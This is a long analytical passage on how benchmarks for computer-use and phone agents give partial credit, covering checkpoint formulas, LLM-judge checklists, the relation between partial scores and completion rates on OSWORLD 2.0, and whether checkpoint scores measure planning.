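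Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison for milestone graphs in *DynSTEER*. Their system reads the user's request, the available tools and a description of the starting state. It aims to produce six candidate plans and rejects any that name a nonexistent tool, contain circular dependencies or pass the wrong kind of data between steps. It then keeps each milestone that appears in a majority of the valid plans (four if all six are valid). It selects the arrows between milestones in the same way and removes redundant ones.

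Shi and colleagues compared the generated graphs with the expert-written graphs of Lu and colleagues. For tool operations, precision was 84.0% and recall was 81.9%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 82.9%, or 87.3% with averaging that gives rare tools more influence. For minefields, precision was 91.8% but recall was only 75.3%, so the generated graphs missed about a quarter of the dangerous actions that the experts had listed. The graphs' overall structure scored 0.789 for similarity to the expert versions, where 1 is a perfect match. Every graph was valid, but this result is much less informative than the others because the system filters out invalid plans.

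The recall for tool operations is good. It is well above the 66% that Deng and colleagues' figures imply, although a task with a short list of named tools is probably easier to break down than one that uses whole phone applications. The minefield result is more worrying, because under Lu and colleagues' rules an agent that sends money to the wrong account loses all its credit only if somebody has listed that as a minefield.

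The majority vote can also remove steps that have alternatives. Suppose three plans for the expense claim open the bank account and three use the emailed statement. Neither step gets four votes, so the graph includes neither. An agent could then use either source without losing credit, which would correct the unfair result in the earlier example. But an agent that skipped the comparison would also keep full credit.

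### Judging a checklist from the log

GCPC lets the judge abstain rather than count missing evidence as failure, but this means a run can get a high score from very little evidence. If the judge answers yes to two items and abstains on the other eight, the score is 1.0. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items the judge could decide, which here is 0.2. They chose not to count each abstention as a no, although this would have made the scores of passing and failing runs differ more, because it would penalize agents for what the log did not record.

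The judge's evidence is also limited to what the agent saw. In the expense example, the agent never opens the second email, so its log contains an old receipt, a form with the same amount, and no evidence against the claim. Unless the checklist includes the corrected figure, the judge could answer yes to all six items and give the run 1.0.

A second version of GCPC adds the official pass/fail result as one more item, which would lower this run's score from 6/6 to 6/7, or about 0.86. When a run passes, this version also changes any item covered by an official test to yes. When a run fails, the other answers stay the same, because the overall result doesn't identify which requirement the agent missed.

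To test whether the judge uses the evidence, Qin and colleagues took 218 items that it had marked yes and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no in 73.5% of cases, abstained in 4.6%, and still answered yes in 21.9%. This is a serious weakness for office tasks, where agents often fail by producing a plausible but wrong figure.

Changing the judge affected the scores much more than repeating the marking did. When the same judge marked the same runs three times, agreement was 0.905 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the original judge, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.615.

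### What the AUC of 0.689 means

Qin and colleagues also tested whether GCPC gives higher scores to runs that pass the official tests. They used the version that leaves out the official result and measured the AUC (area under the ROC curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. GCPC reached 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge gave each run a single overall mark and 0.613 for asking the same five general questions about every task.

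The advantage over a single mark is likely but not certain. The estimated difference in the paired comparison was 0.056 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.118). The result shows that the log and checklist contain some information about whether a run passed, but it does not mean that 69% of the checklist answers are correct.

If the checklist were complete and the judge accurate, every passing run would score 1 and every failing run would score less, so the AUC would be 1 however much partial credit the failing runs received. The actual AUC was only 0.689, and passing runs scored on average only 0.121 higher than failing runs. The AUC could be below 1 because the checklist lacked items, the judge made mistakes or the log lacked evidence, but it does not show which of these causes were responsible.

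Missing evidence is part of the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Qin and colleagues compared one successful and one unsuccessful run for each task. Of the 74 pairs they could compare, 58 tied, and the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In one pair, both runs satisfied all three items taken from the bug report, and only the official tests revealed a difference. The method did better on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only two.

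AUC doesn't test whether a scoring method ranks failed runs by how much progress they made, which is the main purpose of partial credit. A method could give every passing run a 1, assign random lower scores to the failing runs, and still have an AUC of 1. Researchers need another measure of progress to check how the method ranks failed runs.

### Comparing scores with human judgements of progress

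Qin and colleagues asked five people to assess 96 runs from 12 tasks before showing them the checklists. When the annotators preferred one run of a task to another, GCPC matched their preference 73.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for TICK, an earlier method for generating checklists, and 61.3% for a single overall mark. GCPC's lead over TICK was therefore about a third of its lead over the single mark. The correlation with the annotators' ratings of overall progress was 0.382 for GCPC and 0.218 for the single mark, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

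The human ratings were also an uncertain standard. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.466 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs 7.88, so they too found it hard to recognise failure from the logs alone.

Ma and colleagues found much stronger agreement between their progress rate and human ratings. They collected 60 runs from three language models for each of eight task types. Four of the paper's authors rated each run at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% progress without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 for every task type.

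This is good evidence that the progress rate matches its designers' idea of progress. But the authors had also labelled the subgoals, and people who have spent weeks dividing tasks in a particular way are likely to judge progress the same way. The tasks probably also made progress easier to judge, since text adventures and household simulations report most changes explicitly, whereas the SkillsBench logs often omit the state of the final files.

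A correlation also ignores differences in scale. If the automatic score were always half the human rating, the correlation would still be 1, but a run that people considered 80% complete would score 0.40. Ma and colleagues' result therefore supports using the progress rate to rank runs of the same type of task, but it does not show that a score of 0.8 means four fifths of the work was done.

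## How passed checkpoints become a score, and how far it departs from full completion

Even with a complete list of accurate checks, a benchmark still needs a formula to combine the results. The expense agent that submitted the old amount passed five of its six checkpoints, which would earn it anywhere from 0 to 0.83 depending on the benchmark's formula.

### Ways of combining the checkpoints

The simplest formula is the plain fraction. For a run with $n$ checkpoints, let $c_i$ be 1 if the run passes checkpoint $i$ and 0 if it fails:

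$$\text{plain fraction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The claim with the old amount scores 5/6, or 0.83. The plain fraction gives the same score to a run in which the agent submits a perfect claim but forgets to message the manager. The employee would much prefer this second run, since the forgotten message costs them nothing.

Weights can. If checkpoint $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, the score becomes

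$$\text{weighted fraction} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the correct amount is worth five points and the other checkpoints are worth one point each. The claim with the old amount then gets 5 of 10 points, and the correct claim with no message gets 9 of 10. *OSWORLD 2.0* also uses weights, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Weights increase the penalty for a serious mistake, but the agent can still earn points from the other checkpoints, so the claim with the old amount scores 0.50 even though somebody has to withdraw it.

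Xu and colleagues, who built the simulated software company, reserve half of the score for finishing the whole task:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 for full completion and 0 otherwise. With equal points for all six checkpoints, the claim with the old amount scores 0.5 × 5/6, or 0.42. Correcting the amount would raise this to 1. The last checkpoint passed therefore adds 0.58, seven times the 0.08 that each of the other five adds. This gives a developer a strong reason to work on finishing tasks. The bonus does not depend on which checkpoint is missing, so the run with the forgotten message also scores 0.42.

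A gate does single out one condition. It multiplies the score by $g$, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{gated score} = g \times \text{fraction}$$

With a gate on the correct amount, the old claim scores 0 and the run with the forgotten message still scores 0.83. The minefield rule of Lu and colleagues is also a gate, since it sets the score to zero after a forbidden event. A milder gate caps the score, for example at 0.5. Full completion is equivalent to putting a zero-score gate on every checkpoint.

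| Formula | Claim with the old amount | Correct claim, no message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Weighted, amount worth half the points | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Half-weight bonus for finishing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gate on the amount, limit of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Gate on the amount, zero | 0 | 0.83 |
| Full completion | 0 | 0 |

The gate on the amount probably comes closest to how an employer would see these two runs. But an agent that enters the wrong amount then scores zero, the same as one that never opened the inbox, which is the problem partial scores were meant to solve. The gate also makes the whole score depend on one check. If the program that reads the form accepts only "€1,250" and the agent enters "1250", a perfect claim scores zero. Publishing the ungated fraction beside the gated score would help with both problems, because readers could see when a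 single check had decided the result.

Whoever designs the formula also has to decide whether harmful side effects should lower the score, through a heavy weight or a gate. The leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* reports them separately from task completion, so an agent that does everything asked of it but causes some damage can still get a full completion score.

### How the two averages are related

Benchmarks average these scores over many tasks, and a simple identity then connects the mean partial score with the completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks and finishes $K$ of them. Each finished task contributes 1 to the total. The remaining $N-K$ tasks contribute some average amount $u$, which is the mean partial score on unfinished tasks. The mean partial score $P$ is therefore

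$$P = \frac{K + (N-K)\,u}{N} = C + (1-C)\,u$$

where $C = K/N$ is the completion rate. Solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \frac{P-C}{1-C}$$

Suppose an agent handles 100 expense claims. It gets 30 exactly right and submits the other 70 with an old amount, scoring 0.83 on each. Its mean partial score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.83, or 0.88, and its completion rate is 0.30. Someone who knew only those two averages could work out that the agent averaged 0.83 on the claims it got wrong.

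The identity is useful because most benchmarks publish $P$ and $C$ but not $u$. It holds if every finished task scores 1, both averages cover the same runs, and each task counts equally. Weights, gates and the half-weight bonus don't affect it, because a run that passes everything still scores 1 under all of them.

*OSWORLD 2.0* meets the conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper that tests new agent software on the benchmark, counts a task as complete only when its final score is 1, and averages the partial scores over all 108 tasks. Anthropic defines both measures the same way in its results for Claude Fable 5.1, which use five runs of each task.

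Several of the methods described earlier don't meet these conditions. Milsom adds up points across tasks, so a five-point task counts for more than a three-point one. For example, an agent that finishes a two-point task and earns half the points on a ten-point task averages 0.75 per task but earns only 7 of the 12 points, or 0.58. In the GCPC checklists of Qin and colleagues, the official tests decide whether a run passes, and a run that passes can still score below 1. A benchmark that accepts any run scoring above 0.8 can also pass runs that score below 1. If finished tasks score $p$ on average, the first term becomes $Cp$, and a reader needs to know $p$ to work out anything about the unfinished tasks.

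The older results of Xu and colleagues show why the formula has to come first. Their best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. With only nine points between the two, it might seem that the agent achieved very little on the tasks it failed. But half of the partial score is the bonus for finishing. Writing $F$ for the average share of points earned,

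$$0.393 = 0.5F + 0.5 \times 0.303 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 0.483$$

The agent earned 48.3% of the points per task on average. The identity then gives

$$u = \frac{0.483 - 0.303}{1 - 0.303} \approx 0.26$$

The agent earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. For the same runs, the gap between the checkpoint score and the full completion rate is 18 percentage points with the plain fraction and nine with the bonus. Comparing these results with those of another benchmark requires removing the bonus first.

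### The scores on OSWORLD 2.0

The newest scores come from version 2.1 of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores on the "offline set" of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Fable 5.1, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It gives no completion rates.

Without a completion rate, a score of 89.3% could come from agents that finish very different shares of their tasks. If Fable 5.2 earned 62% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish, it would have finished about 72% of all tasks. If it earned 80% on them, it would have finished only about 47%. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their expense claims unsupervised.

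The most recent models with both figures are slightly older. Anthropic ran three of its models on the August 2026 release of version 2.0. The table compares their results with those *OSWORLD 2.0* reports for June, when agents could take several actions in one step. The last column is calculated from the identity.

| Model | Release | Completion rate | Mean partial score | Mean partial score on unfinished tasks |
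|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 39.6% | 75.4% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August | 36.1% | 72.9% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The best completion rate doubled between the two groups, but the gap between the partial score and the completion rate barely changed, from 34 points for Opus 4.8 to 36 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 left fewer tasks unfinished, which narrows the gap, but received more partial credit on each one, which widens it. The gap must eventually shrink if completion rates keep rising, because neither measure can exceed 100%, but so far the partial score hasn't become a closer guide to the completion rate as agents have improved.

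Some of the improvement comes from changes to the test. The August release altered tasks and grading, and Anthropic made further corrections. Steel.dev, which tracks published agent scores, lists an earlier partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, nearly five points below the 75.4% in the table. Moving to version 2.1 similarly raised Fable 5.1's score from 77.9% to 83.5%, so 83.5% is the fair comparison for Fable 5.2's 89.3%. However, the two Fable models received a zero whenever their safety filters interrupted a task, so their scores probably understate what they can do.

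The differences within the August group are also small. Fable 5.1 completed the task in about 225 of its 540 runs (five on each of 108 tasks), and Opus 5 in about 214.

Product announcements also report partial scores, which readers can easily mistake for completion rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0*, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, these are partial scores on the offline subset. If Astra earned as much partial credit on its unfinished tasks as Opus 5 did, it completed only about a third of its tasks. This is a guess, because the two companies tested different sets of tasks.

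The last column of the table gives averages, which can hide wide variation between runs. In a separate analysis of one run per model, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, Opus 4.7 on 31% and MiniMax M3 on 45%. Across all the models in that analysis, the runs that scored above zero had a median score of 0.44. An average of about 0.4 on unfinished tasks therefore combines many runs that scored zero with others that got much further. It doesn't mean that agents usually got 40% of the way, or that they were usually one small correction away from success, as the expense agent was.

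### Why a longer list widens the gap

The gap is far larger on the Legal Agent Benchmark, another benchmark in the same set of Anthropic results, created by the legal software company Harvey AI. The agent receives emails, templates and other files and must produce a finished legal document, but it doesn't have to work through a series of live applications. A model judge marks the document against criteria written by experts, with a median of 56 per task. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 19.09% of tasks.

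On *OSWORLD 2.0*, the same model had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of tasks. Its partial score was higher on the legal tasks, but its completion rate was less than half as high. Both comparisons are weak evidence of whether the model is better at legal work or at operating a computer, because the legal tasks have about twice as many conditions, each of which the model can fail.

If the average is taken task by task, the identity gives a mean score of 0.89 on unfinished legal tasks. For a task with 56 criteria, that means about six failures. The average doesn't distinguish between six small omissions, which a lawyer might fix in a few minutes, and six failures that include one concerning the wrong client, which might require starting again.

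A simple calculation shows how the failures are spread. Suppose the agent had the same 90.81% chance of meeting every criterion, independently of the others. It would then meet all 56 with a probability of

$$0.9081^{56} \approx 0.0045$$

or about once in 220 attempts. In fact, it succeeded on nearly one task in five. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks, while others are free of them. This is helpful for anyone who wants to use such an agent, because it means there may be a recognisable kind of task that it does well.

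Grading errors also cause more correct work to fail when the list is longer. An error rate of 1% per check would fail 24% of correct runs with 27 checkpoints and 43% of perfect documents with 56 criteria, so some of the legal tasks marked incomplete may have failed because of the judge's mistakes.

The number of checkpoints can also change a partial score when the agent's work stays the same. Suppose the expense grader splits "found the receipt" into three checkpoints for opening the inbox, searching for the hotel and opening the right message. The claim with the old amount now passes seven of eight checkpoints, and its score rises from 0.83 to 0.88. Full completion stays at 0 however finely the grader divides the correct steps, because the amount is still wrong.

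### When the two measures disagree about which agent is better

In the June results, Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score, 49.5% against 48.9%, because it earned more credit on the tasks it left unfinished. A model that completes fewer tasks has the higher partial score whenever its total extra credit on unfinished tasks exceeds the other model's lead in completion.

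The size of the bonus for finishing can determine which agent ranks higher in such cases. Under the formula of Xu and colleagues, Opus 4.7 would score 33.6% and GPT-5.5 would score 31.3%, so the order would again match the completion rates. The partial scores are so close that a bonus of only about 10% of the total would be enough to produce this order.

Cost per result also depends on the measure. Opus 4.7 cost about $33.60 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25.50. Dividing by the completion rate gives $185 per finished task for Opus 4.7 and $196 for GPT-5.5, which are nearly equal. Dividing by the partial score gives $69 for a full task's worth of credit for Opus 4.7 and $52 for GPT-5.5, which makes GPT-5.5 look about a quarter cheaper. But that credit can come from several unfinished tasks that a person then has to sort out.

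These reversals are uncommon on the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark. The leaderboard lists both measures for 24 entries at the 500-step limit. Of the 275 pairs of entries with different completion rates, only 13, or about 5%, rank in opposite orders under the two measures. The completion rates in each of those 13 pairs are less than six points apart, so strong agents still rank above weak ones under both measures.

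For agents that close, chance and differences in testing matter at least as much as the choice of measure. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by five or six tasks out of 108. The leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 with the same settings. One has a completion rate of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%, and the other has 31.43% and 68.31%. Those completion rates are 13 points apart, more than twice the difference in any of the reversed pairs.

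The two entries may not cover the same tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does, so the higher entry may leave out 11 tasks. Counting all 11 as failures would lower its completion rate to 39.8%, which would narrow the difference but not remove it. A completion rate therefore depends on how testers count runs that crash or never start.

Still, people mostly use leaderboards to choose between agents that are close together. Epoch AI and Steel.dev draw on the same numbers but order Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differently. Epoch AI charts the completion rate, which puts Opus 4.7 ahead. Steel.dev ranks by partial score, because partial scores separate agents more clearly, and this puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

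On the tracker, Simular, which also helped build the benchmark, reports a partial score of 73.0% and a completion rate of 28.25% for its agent Sai. Snorkel's lower entry for Opus 5 at maximum reasoning has 68.31% and 31.43%. Sai is nearly five points ahead on partial credit but about three points behind on finished tasks. With a half-weight bonus for full completion, Sai would still lead by 50.6% to 49.9%.

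The same thing has happened outside *OSWORLD 2.0*. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as having more than a thousand tasks from 55 professional fields, with graders that compare an agent's output files with hidden reference answers. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a news item on the results in June, the top agent passed 24.0% of tasks with a mean score of 42.8%, and the runner-up passed 23.0% with a mean score of 45.8%. Both used GPT-5.5 and differed only in the software around the model. A difference of one percentage point in pass rate is very small, so the two were probably about equally good at finishing tasks, and the runner-up may have got further on the tasks it didn't pass.

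### What extra computation bought

Developers can give an agent more computation by allowing more steps or letting the model reason longer before it acts. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that "extra inference buys partial credit, not completion". If this is true, more computation moves an agent further into its tasks without getting many of them done.

Part of the paper's evidence is a comparison between different models, which doesn't support the claim. Opus 4.8 produced six times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as GPT-5.5, and its lead was larger in completion rate (7.6 points) than in partial score (5.3 points). A few lines later, the paper itself draws nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing Opus's advantage to turning progress into finished tasks. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens, because the models themselves differ.

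Runs of the same model with different step limits are better evidence. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard has results at 150, 300 and 500 steps. Each cell below gives the completion rate, then the mean partial score.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
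| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.9% / 7.1% | 4.6% / 14.4% | 4.6% / 22.1% |

Raising Opus 4.7's step limit from 300 to 500 increased its partial score by 9.3 points. Over 108 tasks, that equals the credit for ten completed tasks, but the agent completed only one more. Kimi K2.6 gained nearly eight points from the same change and completed no additional tasks.

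It holds less well at low step limits. Raising the limit from 150 to 300 steps increased the number of tasks Opus 4.7 finished from five to 14. The agent was running out of steps at 150, since it used an average of 318 when the limit allowed. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from a higher limit because it packs several actions into a step and needed only about 95 steps.

Partial credit rises before the completion rate because of how the two are calculated. Each additional checkpoint raises the partial score, but the completion rate rises only when a run passes all of its checkpoints. An agent that improves from 40% to 60% on every unfinished task raises its partial score considerably but completes no more tasks. If it then improves from 60% to 100% on some of them, the completion rate rises too. A flat completion rate can therefore mean that the extra steps are wasted, or that they haven't yet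 brought the agent far enough to finish.

More reasoning had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.6. At the medium setting, it completed 9.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 33.9%. At the maximum setting, its partial score rose to 41.5%, but it completed one fewer task, which lowered its completion rate to 8.3%. These figures imply that its average credit on unfinished tasks rose from 27% to 36%.

Batching, which lets an agent take several actions in one step, did the reverse for Opus 4.7. Its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. The agent produced about 150,000 tokens per task either way but made nearly twice as many tool calls with batching. Fitting more actions into the 500-step limit may have helped it finish what it had started, but then the partial score should have risen as well. The gain was only four or five tasks out of 108, so it could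 also be luck.

The pattern is different again for Opus 5, a newer model, whose completion rate rose nearly as much as its partial score, in percentage points, when it used more reasoning. The leaderboard has two entries for each reasoning setting, with no explanation. Between medium and maximum reasoning, the higher entries rose from 33.0% to 44.3% in completion rate and from 64.9% to 77.7% in partial score. The lower entries rose from 25.3% to 31.4% in completion rate and from 60.5% to 68.3% in partial score.

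The change between those two settings isn't steady. Among the higher entries, going from "high" to "xhigh" reasoning raised the partial score from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered the completion rate from 36.9% to 33.3%. If the entries belong together, the overall trend suggests that the June finding describes agents that were still some distance from finishing most of their tasks. At the medium setting, Opus 5 earned nearly half of the credit on the tasks it failed, compared with 27% for Sonnet 4.6, so a little more work was more likely to complete one of Opus 5's failed tasks.

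## Whether checkpoint scores measure planning

A higher partial score may mean that an agent planned better, or only that it clicked the right buttons more often. Deng and colleagues meant their checkpoints to test planning. Every task in their phone benchmark starts from the home screen, so the agent has to work out which applications it needs and when to use them. But most checkpoints depend on carrying out the plan as well as making it.

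In one sample run, the user asks for air tickets from Beijing to Shanghai on December 12th. The agent opens the travel application Ctrip, selects air tickets, replaces the default cities with the right ones and tries to enter the date, but gets an error. It presses the search button anyway. The agent scores 1 out of 1 for using the right application and 5 out of 6 for following the expected path.

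The agent missed the date checkpoint because it tried to type the date into a part of the screen that didn't accept it, and then ignored the error. The grader counts only actions that succeed, so it gives a failed attempt the same score as a forgotten step. A developer who saw only the scores might therefore conclude that the agent had made a planning mistake by forgetting the date.

### Five abilities behind a checkpoint

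At least five abilities can affect whether an agent passes a checkpoint. The table shows how each one applies to the expense claim and gives a check that comes close to isolating it.

| Ability | Closest check | Why the result may still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing applications | The agent opened the bank account | It may have opened every application in turn |
| Ordering steps | The agent looked at the inbox again just before submitting | It may do this on every task out of habit |
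| Carrying information between applications | The form holds the employee number from an earlier report | A failure may come from a typing error |
| Operating the interface | The agent attached the receipt when told which file to use and where to put it | It may have misunderstood the instruction |
| Noticing that a step failed | The agent re-entered a value that the form had rejected | In some runs the form rejects nothing |

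The correct amount in the submitted form can depend on all five abilities. An agent that enters it correctly probably did most of the earlier work properly. If the amount is wrong, the checkpoint doesn't show which ability was missing. A check on a single action is narrower, but an agent can often pass it without a sensible plan.

### What the 2024 phone tests found

The phone benchmark has 832 tasks. Of these, 332 are simple requests within one application, 300 are longer requests within one application, and 200 need several applications. Deng and colleagues tested four language models, all of them now long out of date. These are the results for the multi-app tasks, on which each agent had at most 50 steps:

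| Model | Right application | Right path | Completion rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 26.5% | 44.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.2% | 44.1% | 15.5% | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-70B | 40.0% | 41.2% | 13.5% | 48.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.7% | 21.4% | 8.0% | 49.5 |

The path score includes the application checks as well as the key phrases and commands, and for two of the models it is higher than the application score. An agent can pick up key phrases such as "Beijing" in the first application without ever opening the second. GPT-4 appears to lose some tasks when choosing applications, more along the path and more at the end, but the scores don't necessarily measure successive stages.

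Deng and colleagues looked into the low completion rates and found that agents struggled to decide when to move from one application to the next. The agents kept exploring the current one, and they judged their own progress less accurately as the run went on. The step counts fit this account, since the averages are so close to the limit that most runs must have used all or nearly all of their steps.

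The software around the model has it write a plan at the start, listing the applications it needs and what to do in each. An agent could list the right two applications, spend all 50 steps in the first and fail the check for the second. In the scores, this failure would look like a bad choice of applications, even though the plan was fine.

Some of what looks like poor planning was probably a lack of memory. On multi-app tasks, the researchers shortened the action history to the latest 20 entries to fit the models' limited context. After 40 steps, an agent could no longer see the first half of its work, which helps explain why it couldn't tell what it had finished.

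### When the completion rate was the faulty measure

On the simple tasks, LLaMA-13B had a completion rate of 44.6% but a path score of 34.9%. If every completed task had passed all its checkpoints, the path score would have been at least 44.6%. The runs counted as complete must have passed an average of at most 78% of their checkpoints (34.9/44.6), and less if the failed runs earned any credit.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to faults in the completion rate. Weaker models stopped before finishing, and GPT-4, which judged the final result, accepted some of these runs as complete. This may also explain why GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher completion rate than GPT-4 on the longer single-app tasks (64% against 63%), although its path score was six points lower.

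They read the output files, which directly supports their explanation, but they don't report how many runs the judge got wrong. Part of the gap could also come from agents completing a task without passing every checkpoint. For example, if a user asks the agent to open the map, tapping the icon completes the task but misses any checkpoint for the command that opens it. Whatever the cause, the checkpoints exposed a disagreement that the completion rate alone would have hidden. Stopping early is also a failure to notice that work remains, which can happen even when the agent's plan is good.

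### Taking the plan away

A more direct test of whether a score reflects planning is to remove the plan and see how the score changes. Deng and colleagues did this with GPT-4, but only on single-app tasks. They also tried removing the "thought", a short note the model writes after each action about what changed on the screen, what it has finished and what to do next.

The published results for the longer tasks have a problem. They appear here under the column headings as printed:

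| Setting | Average steps | Right application | Right path | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 13.94 | 63 | 72.66 | 77 |
| No plan | 17.09 | 52 | 58.02 | 62 |
| No thought | 19.54 | 63 | 18.31 | 20 |

The main results for GPT-4 on these tasks contain the same numbers in a different order, with 63 as the completion rate, 72.66 as the application score and 77.35 as the path score. The headings of the smaller table therefore seem to be in the wrong order. But reordering them would mean that removing the thought left the completion rate at exactly 63% while both checkpoint scores fell to about 20%, which is hard to believe. The smaller table is also described as covering a subset of 200 tasks, yet its first row matches the results for all 300, so the rows may not cover the same tasks.

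Whichever headings are right, all three scores fell by 11 to 15 points without the plan, and the agent took about three more steps. On 50 of the simple tasks, the scores fell by four to six points, which is only two or three tasks. Removing the thought lowered two of the three scores by more than 50 points. For this agent, keeping track of what had just happened seems to have mattered more than having a plan written in advance.

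So checkpoint scores depend on planning, but also on other things. In another test, the researchers removed the direct commands, so the agent still wrote a plan but had to do everything by tapping, typing and scrolling. On multi-app tasks, GPT-4's path score fell from 53.0% to 31.7% and its completion rate from 26.5% to 9.5%. Part of the fall in the path score was automatic, because some checkpoints require the commands. The completion rate doesn't require them, and the researchers attributed its fall to trouble with scrolling, exploring pages and clicking graphical buttons. A low path score could therefore come from a bad plan or from clumsy use of the screen.

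Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, repeated the plan-removal test on a much larger scale, with 21,120 runs of a coding agent and four language models. The standard plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and check it. They score how well each run follows this order:

$$\text{order score} = \frac{\text{most phases whose first appearances follow the planned order}}{\text{number of phases in the plan}}$$

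In one failed run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking for the relevant code, then wrote a fix and checked it. It covered all four phases, but only three were in order relative to each other, so its order score was 0.75.

Agents succeeded less often without the plan, and less often still with a poor one. Reminding them of the standard plan every five steps helped. Without a plan, they fell back on routines learned in training, which partly overlapped with the standard plan. An agent can therefore pass checkpoints in the right order without planning for the specific task. Agents followed the plan less closely on a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training. Coding has an unusually standard routine, but expense claims have one too, and an agent that has learned it may look like a good planner until a task departs from the routine, for example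 when a second email changes the amount.

### Rewarding the author's plan

Another objection to checkpoints on the route is that they reward an agent for planning as the task's author would have. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) makes this objection to tests that compare each action with a single recorded solution. It argues that such tests turn the task into imitation and ignore other valid routes and the agent's ability to recover after leaving the recorded one.

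*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It compares plans written by a small model, GPT-5-nano, with plans derived from experts' notes for 104 tasks on live websites. In the model's first plans, written in ordinary language, 60.6% of the human steps had an exact counterpart. Another 29.5% were split into several smaller steps, so much of the mismatch was only a difference in how finely the plans were divided.

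When a plan failed, the model could revise it after seeing how the website worked. The share of exact matches fell to 56.1%, and for plans in a formal planning language it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans. Scoring plans by their resemblance to the human ones would have given higher scores to the plans that worked less well. But the agent also got a second attempt, which would probably have helped even without a new plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better planning.

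Benchmark builders can reasonably reply that checkpoints don't have to require one route. A list can include alternatives or leave the order open, and an agent can pass a final-state check by any route that produces the right result.

A final-state check doesn't show how an agent planned its work. One agent might list the four applications it needs, collect the figures and fill in the expense form once. Another might open emails at random, guess which fields to fill in and keep changing its entries until the portal accepts the claim. If both submit the same correct claim, they get the same score. The second agent may have succeeded by luck, which a developer would want to know before giving it a different form.

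Adding milestones helps only a little. *How GUI Agents Fail* points out that milestones reveal little about what goes wrong between them. An agent that wanders for 100 steps between finding the receipt and opening the form can pass the same milestones as one that goes straight to the form. A benchmark could instead grade the final state and record the route without scoring it. Developers could then study the agent's plan, and an unusual but correct plan would lose no points.

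### Testing a planner without a screen

*MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by removing the screen. In its 1,705 simulated phone tasks, the agent calls tools for jobs such as sending a message or changing a setting. If it needs something done on a screen, it hands the job to another agent and the test ends there, so poor clicking can't lower the score.

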